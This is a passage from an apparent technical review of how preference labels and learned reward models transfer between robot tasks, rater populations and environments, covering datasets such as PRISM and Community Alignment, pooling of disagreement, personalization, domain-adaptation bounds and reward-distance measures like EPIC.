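PrefO2O did better than PEARL on every target task, and its pseudo-labels were more accurate. When the source and target tasks came from different benchmarks with different robots, PrefO2O's success rate fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points, while PEARL's labels became far less accurate. PEARL was not designed for such transfers, and Wang and colleagues had to pad its inputs with zeros to make them the same length. Results from a single source task depended on which task was used, and using several source tasks usually worked best.

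The same experiments show that few-shot preference learning relies heavily on its huge source datasets. With only 100 labels per source task, it did poorly in every case, even though it also received 100 human labels on the target task.

According to the abstract, PrefO2O matches or exceeds methods trained with real human feedback, but the strongest of those methods used labels computed from the target task's true reward. The experiments measured task success or, for walking, the simulator's reward. They therefore show that human judgments of one task can help a robot succeed at another, but not that the robot then moves the way the raters would have liked.

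### Preferences as commands

Sometimes no single way of doing a task is best. A person may want a robot to hold a mug near the rim today and near the base tomorrow. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) treat such preferences as commands. Their labels describe a demonstration as "grasp low" or "grasp high" without ranking one above the other, so the labels are not preference pairs and the method has no reward model.

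The method starts with labeled demonstrations of several source tasks. One network, built on a vision-language model, learns both to carry out a command and to recognize which command a demonstration illustrates. For a new task, the developer supplies unlabeled demonstrations in both styles. A frozen copy of the recognizer labels them, and the policy then trains on them.

In simulation, Hong and colleagues tested five choices: grasping low or high, releasing low or high, passing an obstacle closely or widely, grasping from the side or the top, and placing an object in the center or a corner. The recognizer labeled 96.4% of the target demonstrations correctly. The same kind of image-and-language model without this training labeled 51.8% correctly, about the same as guessing, but it also lacked the arm-position data the recognizer received.

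The policy followed the requested preference in 83.8% of simulated trials, compared with 59.4% for a policy trained on the target demonstrations without labels. The abstract gives 84.8%, but the paper's table, its main text and the average of the five results all give 83.8%. On a real robot arm, the share of trials that followed the preference rose from 52.5% (21 of 40) to 92.5% (37 of 40). Half of these trials tested transfer from carrying objects around an obstacle to pushing a bowl past one, and half tested transfer from air hockey to billiards, where the choice was between a direct shot and a bank shot. The robot completed the task about equally often with both methods, in 38 and 36 trials.

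Several controls show where the improvement came from. All the policies in this table started from the same source training, and the figures are percentages for placement and grasp height, in that order:

| Training on target demonstrations | Completed the task | Followed the preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 and 85 | 80 and 88 |
| Without preference labels | 69 and 95 | 52 and 50 |
| With shuffled labels | 66 and 92 | 50 and 55 |
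| With the recognizer's labels | 86 and 95 | 83 and 90 |
| With the correct labels | 84 and 98 | 98 and 96 |

The policy could already follow both preferences on the new tasks before it trained on them. Training on unlabeled demonstrations erased this ability, because nothing in the data connected movements with commands. The recognizer's labels helped because they were attached to the right demonstrations. The shuffled-label control assigned the same labels to demonstrations at random. The policy then received the same commands just as often but followed them about half the time, as it would by ignoring them.

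These labels probably transfer so well because whether a gripper is high or low on an object is visible and means much the same for a cup and a bottle. The criteria also can't conflict, since the user's command determines which style the policy uses. However, the target demonstrations must already contain both styles, and the user can choose only among the commands in the source data. The method also doesn't predict which style a person would prefer, so it can't replace preference pairs when the user gives no command.

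### Rewards that fail with a new policy

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that reusing a trained reward model can fail even when the task stays the same, although it seems simpler than transferring labels.

Researchers usually train a robot reward model together with a policy. The policy produces movements, labels on those movements improve the reward model, and the improved reward model trains the policy further. Researchers then report how well that policy performs. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. All their labels were synthetic, drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities that the true reward implies.

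One experiment in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labeling, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. More training made the original policy better, but it made new policies trained on the frozen reward model worse. The longer-trained policy had produced mostly good movements, so the comparisons contained little about how to get from bad running to good running. A new policy starts out running badly, and the reward model had learned least about that stage. The effect did not appear in a small grid world, so it may depend on the task.

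Another experiment used a grid with two rooms and gave true reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy rarely left that room, and the reward model sometimes gave very high scores to places outside the room that were rare in its training data. Some new policies went to those places and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models removed the problem, because their errors fell in different places and partly canceled out. The original policies performed about equally well with one reward model or five, so the usual evaluation would not have revealed the difference.

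A change of environment can expose similar errors. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that closely matched the true reward on its training data but followed a different rule. In a new environment, this reward would have led the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

A developer who saves the preference pairs along with the reward model can retrain it later, but the pairs need to include poor movements as well as good ones. Hejna and Sadigh's source data mixed successful movements with random ones and movements made for other tasks. Training a fresh policy on the frozen reward model in the source task, where performance is easy to check, would expose failures caused by a lack of poor examples before the reward model is used on a new robot.

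## One population's judgments used for another

Reusing judgments can go wrong even when the task stays the same. A British company could train a chatbot on an American preference dataset without changing the prompts or responses, so that the only difference is between its users and the people who compared the answers. If both groups prefer the same answers, the company saves the cost of collecting new judgments. If they don't, the chatbot will suit the American judges better than the company's users, and testing on held-out American pairs will not reveal the problem.

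### Two datasets that identify the raters

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. They matched one sample to the British population and one to the American population by age, gender and ethnicity, and spread the rest across 33 more countries. Participants described their background and what they wanted from an AI system, then had up to six conversations: two on any topic, two on something tied to their values and two on something controversial in their community.

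Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers did not define a good answer. To limit the influence of length, they told the models to write at most 50 words. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators picked the best of four responses, both to prompts the researchers supplied and to prompts they wrote themselves. They explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English.

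At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, while PRISM has one person per prompt. Having several people judge the same prompt matters because people who write their own prompts may rate models differently just because they ask about different things. Most older datasets can't be used to compare raters. Anthropic's public data, for example, does not link its judgments to the 115 people who made them.

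### Differences between countries and within them

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often participants rated each one above the others. PaLM 2 placed four positions lower among Americans than overall. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa. Random samples of 100 participants also gave quite different rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

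The participants mostly agreed on general standards. They rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They agreed less on whether an AI system should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Judgments about whether an answer is correct and readable therefore seem safer to reuse for another population than judgments about abortion or religion.

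The researchers also simulated letting one group choose a model for everyone. They took the model with the highest average rating among 100 people and checked how well it suited others. In the American sample, a model chosen by men alone served the whole population worse than one chosen by a representative group. When 100 white participants chose, the average rating across the population was slightly better than with a representative group, but non-white participants were worse off.

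The most popular model among Americans won 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. Random choice would give 25%, so tastes overlapped considerably, though no model was the first choice of a majority.

To measure differences within countries, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts. Each prompt came with one ordinary response from Llama 3.3 70B and three the researchers had selected to express different values. Most of these sets of responses varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from secular to traditional values, and the other from self-expression to "survival", meaning an emphasis on economic and physical security.

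In all five countries, the typical person was near the middle of both dimensions, and a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations. Country is therefore a weak guide to what an individual will choose, and judgments collected from Americans could match the preferences of many Brazilians but not those of many other Americans. The survey probably overstates how often people disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers chose contrasting responses and excluded from the main analysis every case where someone chose the ordinary response.

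### Responses too similar to reveal a preference

Two populations can also appear to agree because the responses they were shown don't differ in the way that divides them. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want an answer that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. If all four responses shown to raters are secular, a religious rater still has to pick one, and may pick the shortest. That choice doesn't reveal the rater's preference for a religious answer, and it may match the choice of a secular rater who also likes short answers.

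Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer the survey prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on two dimensions, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression values. In English, nearly all the models fell on the secular and self-expression side, where only 41% of people scored. When a model wrote four separate answers to a prompt, the set included an answer expressing traditional values 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time, on average.

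The proposed remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one model is prompted to write all four responses together and make them represent diverse values, so that each response makes a similar one less likely. This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, although the prompt did not mention either dimension.

The researchers then tested whether a policy could learn a value from such responses. They kept PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o label the response pairs as someone holding a single value would, such as a consistent traditionalist. Policies fine-tuned on separately written responses, whether from one model or from PRISM's original 21 models, expressed the value barely more than before fine-tuning. Policies fine-tuned on the more varied responses beat the original model in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment isolates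 the effect of the responses but does not measure how well a policy can learn real groups' preferences.

Community Alignment uses this method for three of the four opening responses, and the fourth is an ordinary response. Its raters therefore had more chances to disagree than raters in most datasets. In a dataset without such varied responses, high agreement between two groups is poor evidence that one group's judgments will work for the other.

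### Training on one group and testing on another

*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) directly compared different populations' judgments about fairness in content moderation. Annotators saw pairs of comments, often toxic, that were similar except for the people they mentioned, such as Catholics in one and women in the other. They judged whether deleting only one of the two would be unfair. A thousand annotators judged 20 pairs each, drawn from the 1,500 pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed most.

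Some groups answered differently, but not by much. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for annotators with only a high school education as for those with a bachelor's degree, so if half of the graduates accepted it, 44% of the high school group would. The odds for people aged 38 and over were 0.85 times those for younger people, although the paper's text describes this result the wrong way round. Gender and race made no significant difference to personal opinions.

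The researchers added the earlier annotations and trained each small classifier on one group's labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. The "other group" for Democrats is Republicans, and vice versa.

| Group whose labels form the test | Annotators | Trained on the same group | Trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
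| Women | 1,175 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| Men | 1,423 | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| White | 1,588 | 66.5 | 58.1 |
| Non-White | 1,010 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| Under 38 | 438 | 60.5 | 55.0 |
| 38 and over | 2,160 | 59.1 | 62.9 |
| Democrats | 1,453 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| Republicans | 441 | 58.9 | 58.8 |

Training on a group's own labels had no consistent advantage. Classifiers trained on white annotators' labels did better on both racial groups, and those trained on labels from people under 38 did better on both age groups. Some groups' labels were apparently easier to learn from, much as the English reward model worked best for summaries in all six languages. The number of annotators doesn't explain the age result, since the younger group was much smaller.

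This is encouraging for reuse, but the labels here were guesses about what the average American would think, because the earlier data contained few personal opinions. The classifiers were also not far above chance, so any difference between groups would be hard to detect.

Lerner and colleagues also combined the group classifiers by voting and compared the result with a single classifier trained on everyone's labels. Voting improved accuracy significantly for eight of nine groups. The researchers suggest that it helps by keeping groups with many labels from dominating. But accuracy rose more for white annotators (from 63.0% to 68.4%) than for the others (from 56.5% to 60.5%). Combining several models often raises accuracy regardless of who labeled the data, so giving each group equal weight may not explain the improvement.

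Some evidence suggests larger effects in chatbots. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. It reports that models fine-tuned on different groups' preferences behaved differently. Such differences are evidence of conflicting standards only if they are larger than the differences between models trained on ratings from two random halves of the same group.

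### Dialects and opinions after alignment

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared language models before and after they became chat assistants. In one test, a model had to guess a secret word from the transcript of a game in which one player gives hints about it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The accuracy gap between dialects was about 1 percentage point before fine-tuning and as large as 17.1 points afterward. One version of Mistral 7B improved by 36.3 points in American English, 27.9 in Nigerian English and 20.3 in Indian English.

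Most of the gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and the preference stage changed little. For three of the four chat models, the preference labels came from GPT-4 rather than people. A developer moving to a new population may therefore need to give as much attention to the example responses a model imitates as to the preference judgments.

The models' answers to opinion questions also shifted. On 245 survey questions, Llama 2's answers originally agreed with those of Nigerian respondents 2.5 points more than with those of Americans. The answers from Llama 2 Chat, whose preference labels came from people, agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. The gap between agreement with Americans and agreement with Jordanians grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points in the Americans' favor, while the comparisons with Germany and Australia hardly changed. Meta did not release the version between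 the two training stages, so nobody outside the company can tell which stage caused the shift.

A reward model can also reflect a population's opinions even when the policy trained with it does not. Ryan and colleagues used the Starling reward model to score each of 181 countries as the answer to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' views of countries in a 2017 Gallup poll. The policy trained with Starling did not reproduce this ranking and stayed close to its base model, probably because such questions rarely came up in training. It might reproduce the ranking if a developer reused the reward model on prompts about travel or foreign affairs.

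### How pooling turns disagreement into noise

Suppose 60% of a company's raters belong to one group and 40% to another. For a certain medical question, everyone in the larger group prefers the short answer and everyone in the smaller group prefers the long one. In the pooled data, the short answer wins 60% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when its score is higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

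Now suppose there are no groups, and every rater finds the two answers almost equally good and has a 60% chance of picking the short one. The data and the score difference are the same as before. But always giving the short answer does little harm in this case, while in the first case it gives 40% of users the wrong answer every time.

Majority voting hides even more of the disagreement among raters. If five randomly chosen raters judge each such pair, the short answer wins the vote 68% of the time, and the score difference that best fits the votes rises to about 0.77. The reward model then predicts a stronger preference for the short answer, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

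Several judgments from the same person can show whether a 60/40 split between short and long answers comes from raters with opposing preferences or from raters who are nearly indifferent. On two similar pairs, raters with a real preference choose the same length both times. Raters who are nearly indifferent, each choosing one length 60% of the time, do so only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). Community Alignment is useful for such checks because its median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

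In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how often disagreement between annotators has a cause. They obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets whose creators had released only combined labels. Four people had judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses in MultiPref, and three to five had judged each of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. Annotators favored different responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who clearly preferred it.

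The researchers read samples of these pairs and looked for reasons, of which a pair could have several:

| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved reasons other than mistakes. However, the researchers inferred these reasons from the texts and agreed with each other only moderately. A plausible reason also doesn't show that a preference is stable, since someone who wants a short answer today may want a long one tomorrow.

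Ordinary reward models scored two responses about as far apart when annotators disagreed about them as when they agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label. Language models used as judges had the same problem. One judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of those where they agreed on a clear preference, so win rates don't show disagreement either.

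To detect disputed pairs, Zhang and colleagues predicted a mean and a standard deviation $s$ for each score, as Siththaranjan and colleagues had done. They also allowed for raters judging similar responses similarly, which makes the scores correlated:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_A-r_B)=s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho\, s_A s_B$$

A difference below 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear preference. The model learns to predict the share of annotators who gave each verdict. The correlation $\rho$ is higher when more annotators called the pair a tie.

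Given one disputed and one undisputed pair from MultiPref, this model would identify the disputed one 61.5% of the time, while the ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing. Its accuracy on individual preferences was almost unchanged, at 66.4% compared with 66.3%. The improvement is modest, but it could help a developer decide which prompts need judgments from the new population.

### Adapting to a group or a person

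If two groups' judgments conflict, a developer can first train a model on everyone's judgments and then specialize it to a group, much as Cheng and colleagues did for their four domains. *PAFO* (2026) treats a reward model trained on everyone's judgments as mainly representing the majority, and continues training a copy of it on each smaller group's preference pairs.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead requires one reward model to rank responses equally accurately for every group. For the disputed medical answers, this works only if the model knows the rater's group. Without that information, the model could equalize accuracy only by choosing at random, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 50% for the larger group and from 60% to 50% overall.

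A single person rarely provides enough judgments to train a whole reward model. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) therefore describes responses with features that are the same for everyone and gives each person $i$ their own weights:

$$r_i(x,y)=w_i\cdot\phi(x,y)$$

The features $\phi$ come from many people's judgments. For a new person, the developer keeps them fixed and fits only the weights, using the Bradley-Terry loss. In the simplest version, each judgment changes the weights by

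$$w_i \leftarrow w_i+\alpha\,\big[1-\sigma(w_i\cdot\Delta)\big]\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta=\phi(x,y_c)-\phi(x,y_r)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose one feature measures detail and starts with a weight of 1, so the model expects people to like detailed answers. A new user picks an answer that is one unit less detailed than the alternative. The model had given this choice a probability of 27%, and with $\alpha$ equal to 1 the weight falls to 0.27. A second choice of the same kind lowers it to −0.30, and the model now expects this user to prefer brief answers.

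These weights apply to every prompt, so two choices between recipes also change how the model ranks travel advice. This is efficient if the user always likes brevity, but misleading if they like it only in recipes. The method also can't learn a preference that no feature describes, such as the assembly worker's concern about fragile propellers.

The idea behind this approach is more convincing than the evidence for it. One set of tests used eight public reward models in place of people and treated each in turn as the new user. Reward models' judgments don't vary with fatigue or changes of mind, as people's do, and these models were probably trained on overlapping data, so adapting to them may be much easier than adapting to eight strangers.

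Using information about the user can also introduce bias. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the race or gender mentioned in a prompt and had a Skywork reward model score the same response under both versions. The scores were systematically higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. A constant shift in scores would not affect the ranking of responses to one prompt, but the reward model also favored responses tailored to each version. Reinforcement learning could therefore teach a policy to treat the groups differently even when nobody asked it to.

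### From one request or area of life to another

Users can avoid some of this guesswork by stating what they want. The RMGAP benchmark, published in May 2026, tests whether reward models account for such statements. It has 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. In one set, all four responses define armed robbery. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits the terse, formal response. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

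The best result mentioned earlier, 49.27%, came from Qwen3 235B, a general language model that ranked all four responses at once. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters was almost as accurate, at 49.16%, and picked the better of two responses 69.97% of the time. Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing the preference. The Skywork model kept the same ranking across all three wordings 57.95% of the time, while Qwen did so only 16.34% of the time, which means that Qwen's rankings depended heavily on phrasing.

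Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses in RMGAP, and no user confirmed the intended choices. Still, applying a preference that is in the prompt should be easier than inferring an unstated one. If a reward model often misses preferences in the prompt, there is little reason to expect it to apply one it must infer from the user's choices on another subject.

*Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) presents JARVIS-Bench, which tests whether language models can infer people's preferences from their daily behavior. Forty-two people logged their activities for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Language models then tried to predict the answers. Each question had four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Across 54 models, average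 accuracy was 34.8% with no information about the person and 47.2% with the full log. General knowledge of what people tend to like therefore accounted for nearly half of the improvement over guessing. GPT-6 Astra did best with the log alone, at 55.0%.

To test transfer between areas of life, the researchers removed all events of one kind from the log. Without leisure events, three sizes of GPT-5 lost an average of 12.8 points on questions about leisure. Without events such as waking and going to bed, they lost only 0.7 points on questions about daily routine, presumably because one can also tell from the rest of the log when someone sleeps. The researchers report results only for questions about the same area as the removed events, not for how well leisure events predict tastes in food, for example.

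Leisure events alone raised accuracy on leisure questions by 20.8 points compared with no information. If the full log is at least as useful as leisure events alone, then events from the other areas raise accuracy on these questions by roughly 8 points or more (20.8 minus 12.8). That assumption may be wrong, because GPT-5 did slightly worse overall with the full log than with its first 14 days.

The 8 points may also not reflect real transfer. A language model wrote about half of the logged events to fill gaps, using a summary of each person's survey answers. It could have put a hint about someone's taste in films into the description of a dinner, and part of the apparent connection between areas of life would then come from the model.

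## How to measure whether two tasks are similar enough

In most of the cases so far, developers could tell whether reuse had worked only after collecting target labels or training a policy. Plausible measures of similarity often failed to predict the result. For example, similarity between languages did not predict transfer, and PEARL's distance between robot tasks may largely have reflected which targets were easy to label. A useful measure has to assess separately whether raters apply the same criterion in both tasks and whether the responses differ in the same ways.

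### The angle between two criteria

Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as quality and length. A reward model trained on the source task has weights $a$, and the target raters' criterion has weights $b$. For a pair of target responses, let $\Delta$ be the first response's features minus the second's. The reward model scores the first response higher if $a\cdot\Delta$ is positive, and the raters prefer it if $b\cdot\Delta$ is positive, so the model agrees with the raters whenever these two numbers have the same sign.

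Now assume that $\Delta$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $S$. The two numbers are then also normally distributed, and their correlation is

$$r = \frac{a^{\top} S\, b}{\sqrt{a^{\top} S\, a \;\cdot\; b^{\top} S\, b}}$$

Only the signs matter, so both numbers can be rescaled to a variance of 1. They then behave like the positions of a random point in a plane, measured along two directions that form an angle of $\arccos(r)$. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the center. The signs differ only if it lies in one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as that angle. Together the wedges cover $2\arccos(r)$ of the full circle's $2\pi$, so

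$$P(\text{right order}) = 1 - \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

Suppose the target raters care only about quality, so $b$ is (1, 0), and the reward model has learned to value quality and length equally, so $a$ is (1, 1). If both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $c$, the formula for $r$ simplifies to $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$. The table also includes a reward model that values length twice as much as quality:

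| Correlation of quality and length in target pairs | Accuracy with weights (1, 1) | Accuracy with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93% | 90% |
| 0 | 75% | 65% |
| −0.9 | 57% | 26% |

In the last row, longer responses are usually worse, so the model with weights (1, 2) has an $r$ of −0.68 even though it gives quality a positive weight. Whenever $r$ is below zero, the angle is more than 90 degrees and the reward model's accuracy is below 50%, which is worse than chance.

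Accuracy can fall this far even if the criterion stays the same. If quality and length correlate at 0.9 in the source, a reward model with weights (1, 1) is right on 93% of source pairs, even if the source raters also care only about quality. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) explains why such data does little to correct the weights. Raters reveal how they weigh the two features only on pairs where one response is higher on one feature and lower on the other. If the features have correlation $c$, the share of such pairs is $\tfrac12 - \arcsin(c)/\pi$, which is 50% at $c = 0$ but only 14% at $c = 0.9$.

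Even nearly identical criteria disagree surprisingly often. With an $r$ of 0.95, the reward model still gets 10% of pairs wrong.

Real criteria involve many features that don't follow a normal distribution, but developers can still roughly compare the criteria used in two datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) estimates how strongly the raters in a dataset favored various traits. Politeness scored 0.14 in MultiPref and 0.15 in PRISM, but only 0.01 in general data from Arena, so Arena's votes seem to be poor data for training an assistant to be polite. A low score can mean that raters were indifferent to a trait or that the responses rarely differed in it. Bold and italic text scored 0.17 in MultiPref but 0.01 in PRISM, where answers were limited to about 50 words and had little room for formatting.

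### What unlabeled data can show

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a source-trained model in a new domain. Let $h$ be a rule for deciding which of two responses is better, and let $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ be its error rates on the source and the target. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the limit is

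$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d(S,T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h'}\big[\epsilon_S(h') + \epsilon_T(h')\big]$$

The divergence $d$ depends only on the inputs, here the prompts and responses. Any two rules that the training method could learn disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and $d$ is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of rules. The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest total error on both tasks that any single rule can achieve.

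To prove the formula, let $h^*$ be the rule with the lowest total error. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two rules disagree. They disagree on the target at most $\tfrac12 d$ more often than on the source, and on the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding up these errors gives the formula.

Developers can estimate a divergence of this kind without preference labels by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier misclassifies a share $e$ of each, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it makes no mistakes. A classifier can easily tell English from Korean, so half the divergence would be 1 and the error bound would allow an error rate of 100%. Yet reward models often transfer well between languages. A small divergence suggests that the inputs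 are similar, but a large one does not show that transfer will fail, because the inputs may differ in ways that don't affect the judgments.

Of the three terms, only the joint error depends on the target labels. Suppose the source and target have identical prompts and responses, but the target raters reverse 40% of the judgments. A model that matches the source raters perfectly has a source error of 0 and a target error of 40%, even though the divergence is 0. The joint error is also 40%, because any rule must be wrong on one of the two tasks wherever the labels conflict. As with ANCHOR and DIAL, unlabeled target data cannot show the conflict, because the texts would be the same if the raters agreed.

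Ben-David and colleagues expected differences in labeling to be small, which is reasonable for spam, where users mostly agree. Wu and Choudhury's guarantee for DIAL assumes a single true reward and has no joint-error term. Such assumptions are harder to justify for preference data. A high joint error can mean that the tasks' criteria conflict, but it can also result from noisy labels or a model that is too weak for one of the tasks.

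A developer who has some target labels can minimize a weighted error, $\alpha\,\epsilon_T + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon_S$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the target. Ben-David and colleagues prove that this differs from the target error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac12 d+\lambda)$. In the example with 40% reversed judgments, a target weight of 0.75 limits the difference to 10 percentage points. A higher weight lowers this limit but makes the result depend more on the small sample of target labels. In their sentiment classification experiments, intermediate weights did better than training on only one of the two domains or weighting all examples equally.

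### What comparisons leave undetermined

Robots add a further difficulty because what was impossible in the source environment may be possible in the target. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain consistent with the data even when the data is unlimited.

If people compare short movements of every possible kind, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons determine the reward for every step that can occur. They leave only impossible steps undetermined. If people compare only complete runs from the usual starting positions, the reward for states that the robot can't reach also remains undetermined, and so does potential shaping:

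$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, $\Phi$ assigns each state a number, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. Shaping might add a bonus when a robot approaches a window and subtract it when the robot moves away. Over a complete run, the added terms cancel except for the starting state's number, so shaping does not change which policy is best.

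In this theory, raters' inconsistency is useful because how often they choose the worse of two movements shows how close the movements' rewards are. Raters who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the rewards. Suppose a safe movement has a reward of 1, and a risky one is equally likely to have a reward of 0 or a reward above 1. The order is the same whether the highest reward is 1.5 or 3, but the risky movement averages 0.75 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so a robot that knows only the order can't tell whether to take the risk.

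Rewards that the preference data leaves undetermined usually do no harm while the environment stays the same. Suppose a wall kept a robot arm away from a vase in the source environment. No comparison showed the arm hitting the vase, so a reward model could give hitting it any score and still fit the data. If the target environment has no wall and that score is high, a policy might learn to hit the vase.

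Demonstrations can leave even more about the reward undetermined. Suppose pushing a cup slides it into place half the time and knocks it over the other half. Rewards of 3 for sliding and −1 for knocking over have the same average as rewards of 1 for both, so an expert would behave identically under either scheme. If a new robot's push always knocks the cup over, the push is worth −1 under the first scheme and 1 under the second. Comparing a clip of each outcome would have revealed this difference. The paper proves that for demonstrations and similar data, the learned reward can be almost arbitrary wherever the environment's behavior changes.

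These results assume unlimited data. In practice, a reward model may know almost as little about rare events as about impossible ones.

### A distance between rewards

A policy can perform well in the source environment even when the reward model behind it is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a reward model that ranks A above C and C above B. As long as A is available, the policy chooses it and appears perfect. If A is unavailable in the target environment, the policy chooses C, the user's least favorite outcome.

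Their EPIC distance compares two rewards directly, without training a policy. To remove the effect of shaping, it first replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where the capitals $S$, $S'$ and $A$ stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Shaping changes the original reward and the averages by amounts that cancel, so two rewards that differ only in shaping become identical. The distance is then

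$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of steps. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. The correlation $\rho$ plays the same role as $r$ in the angle formula. With the values of $r$ for weights (1, 1), the distances would be 0.11, 0.38 and 0.62.

EPIC comes with a guarantee about regret, the reward lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward. If $R_1$ is the true reward, $R_2$ the learned one, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ their best policies, then

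$$G_1(\pi_1) - G_1(\pi_2) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D(R_1,R_2)$$

where $G_1$ is the total true reward that a policy earns and $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. The guarantee holds even in an unfamiliar environment, provided the sample of steps covers what the two policies do there. $K$ measures how well it does so: no step may be more than $K$ times as common under either policy as in the sample. If a policy takes a step that the sample lacks, there is no such $K$ and no guarantee. Even with full coverage the limit can be very loose. For 100 states and 4 actions, sampled evenly, $K$ can be as high as 40,000. The guarantee shows that regret disappears as the distance approaches zero, but it rarely gives a developer a useful number.

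The distance was more informative in an experiment where a simulated agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. A reward model trained on synthetic comparisons had a distance of 0.07 from the true reward, while two trained on demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78. The researchers then moved the wall and trained a new policy on each reward. The policy trained on the comparison-based reward scored −5.0, slightly better than the −6.6 for the true reward, while the policies trained on the demonstration-based rewards scored −22.7 and −29.0.

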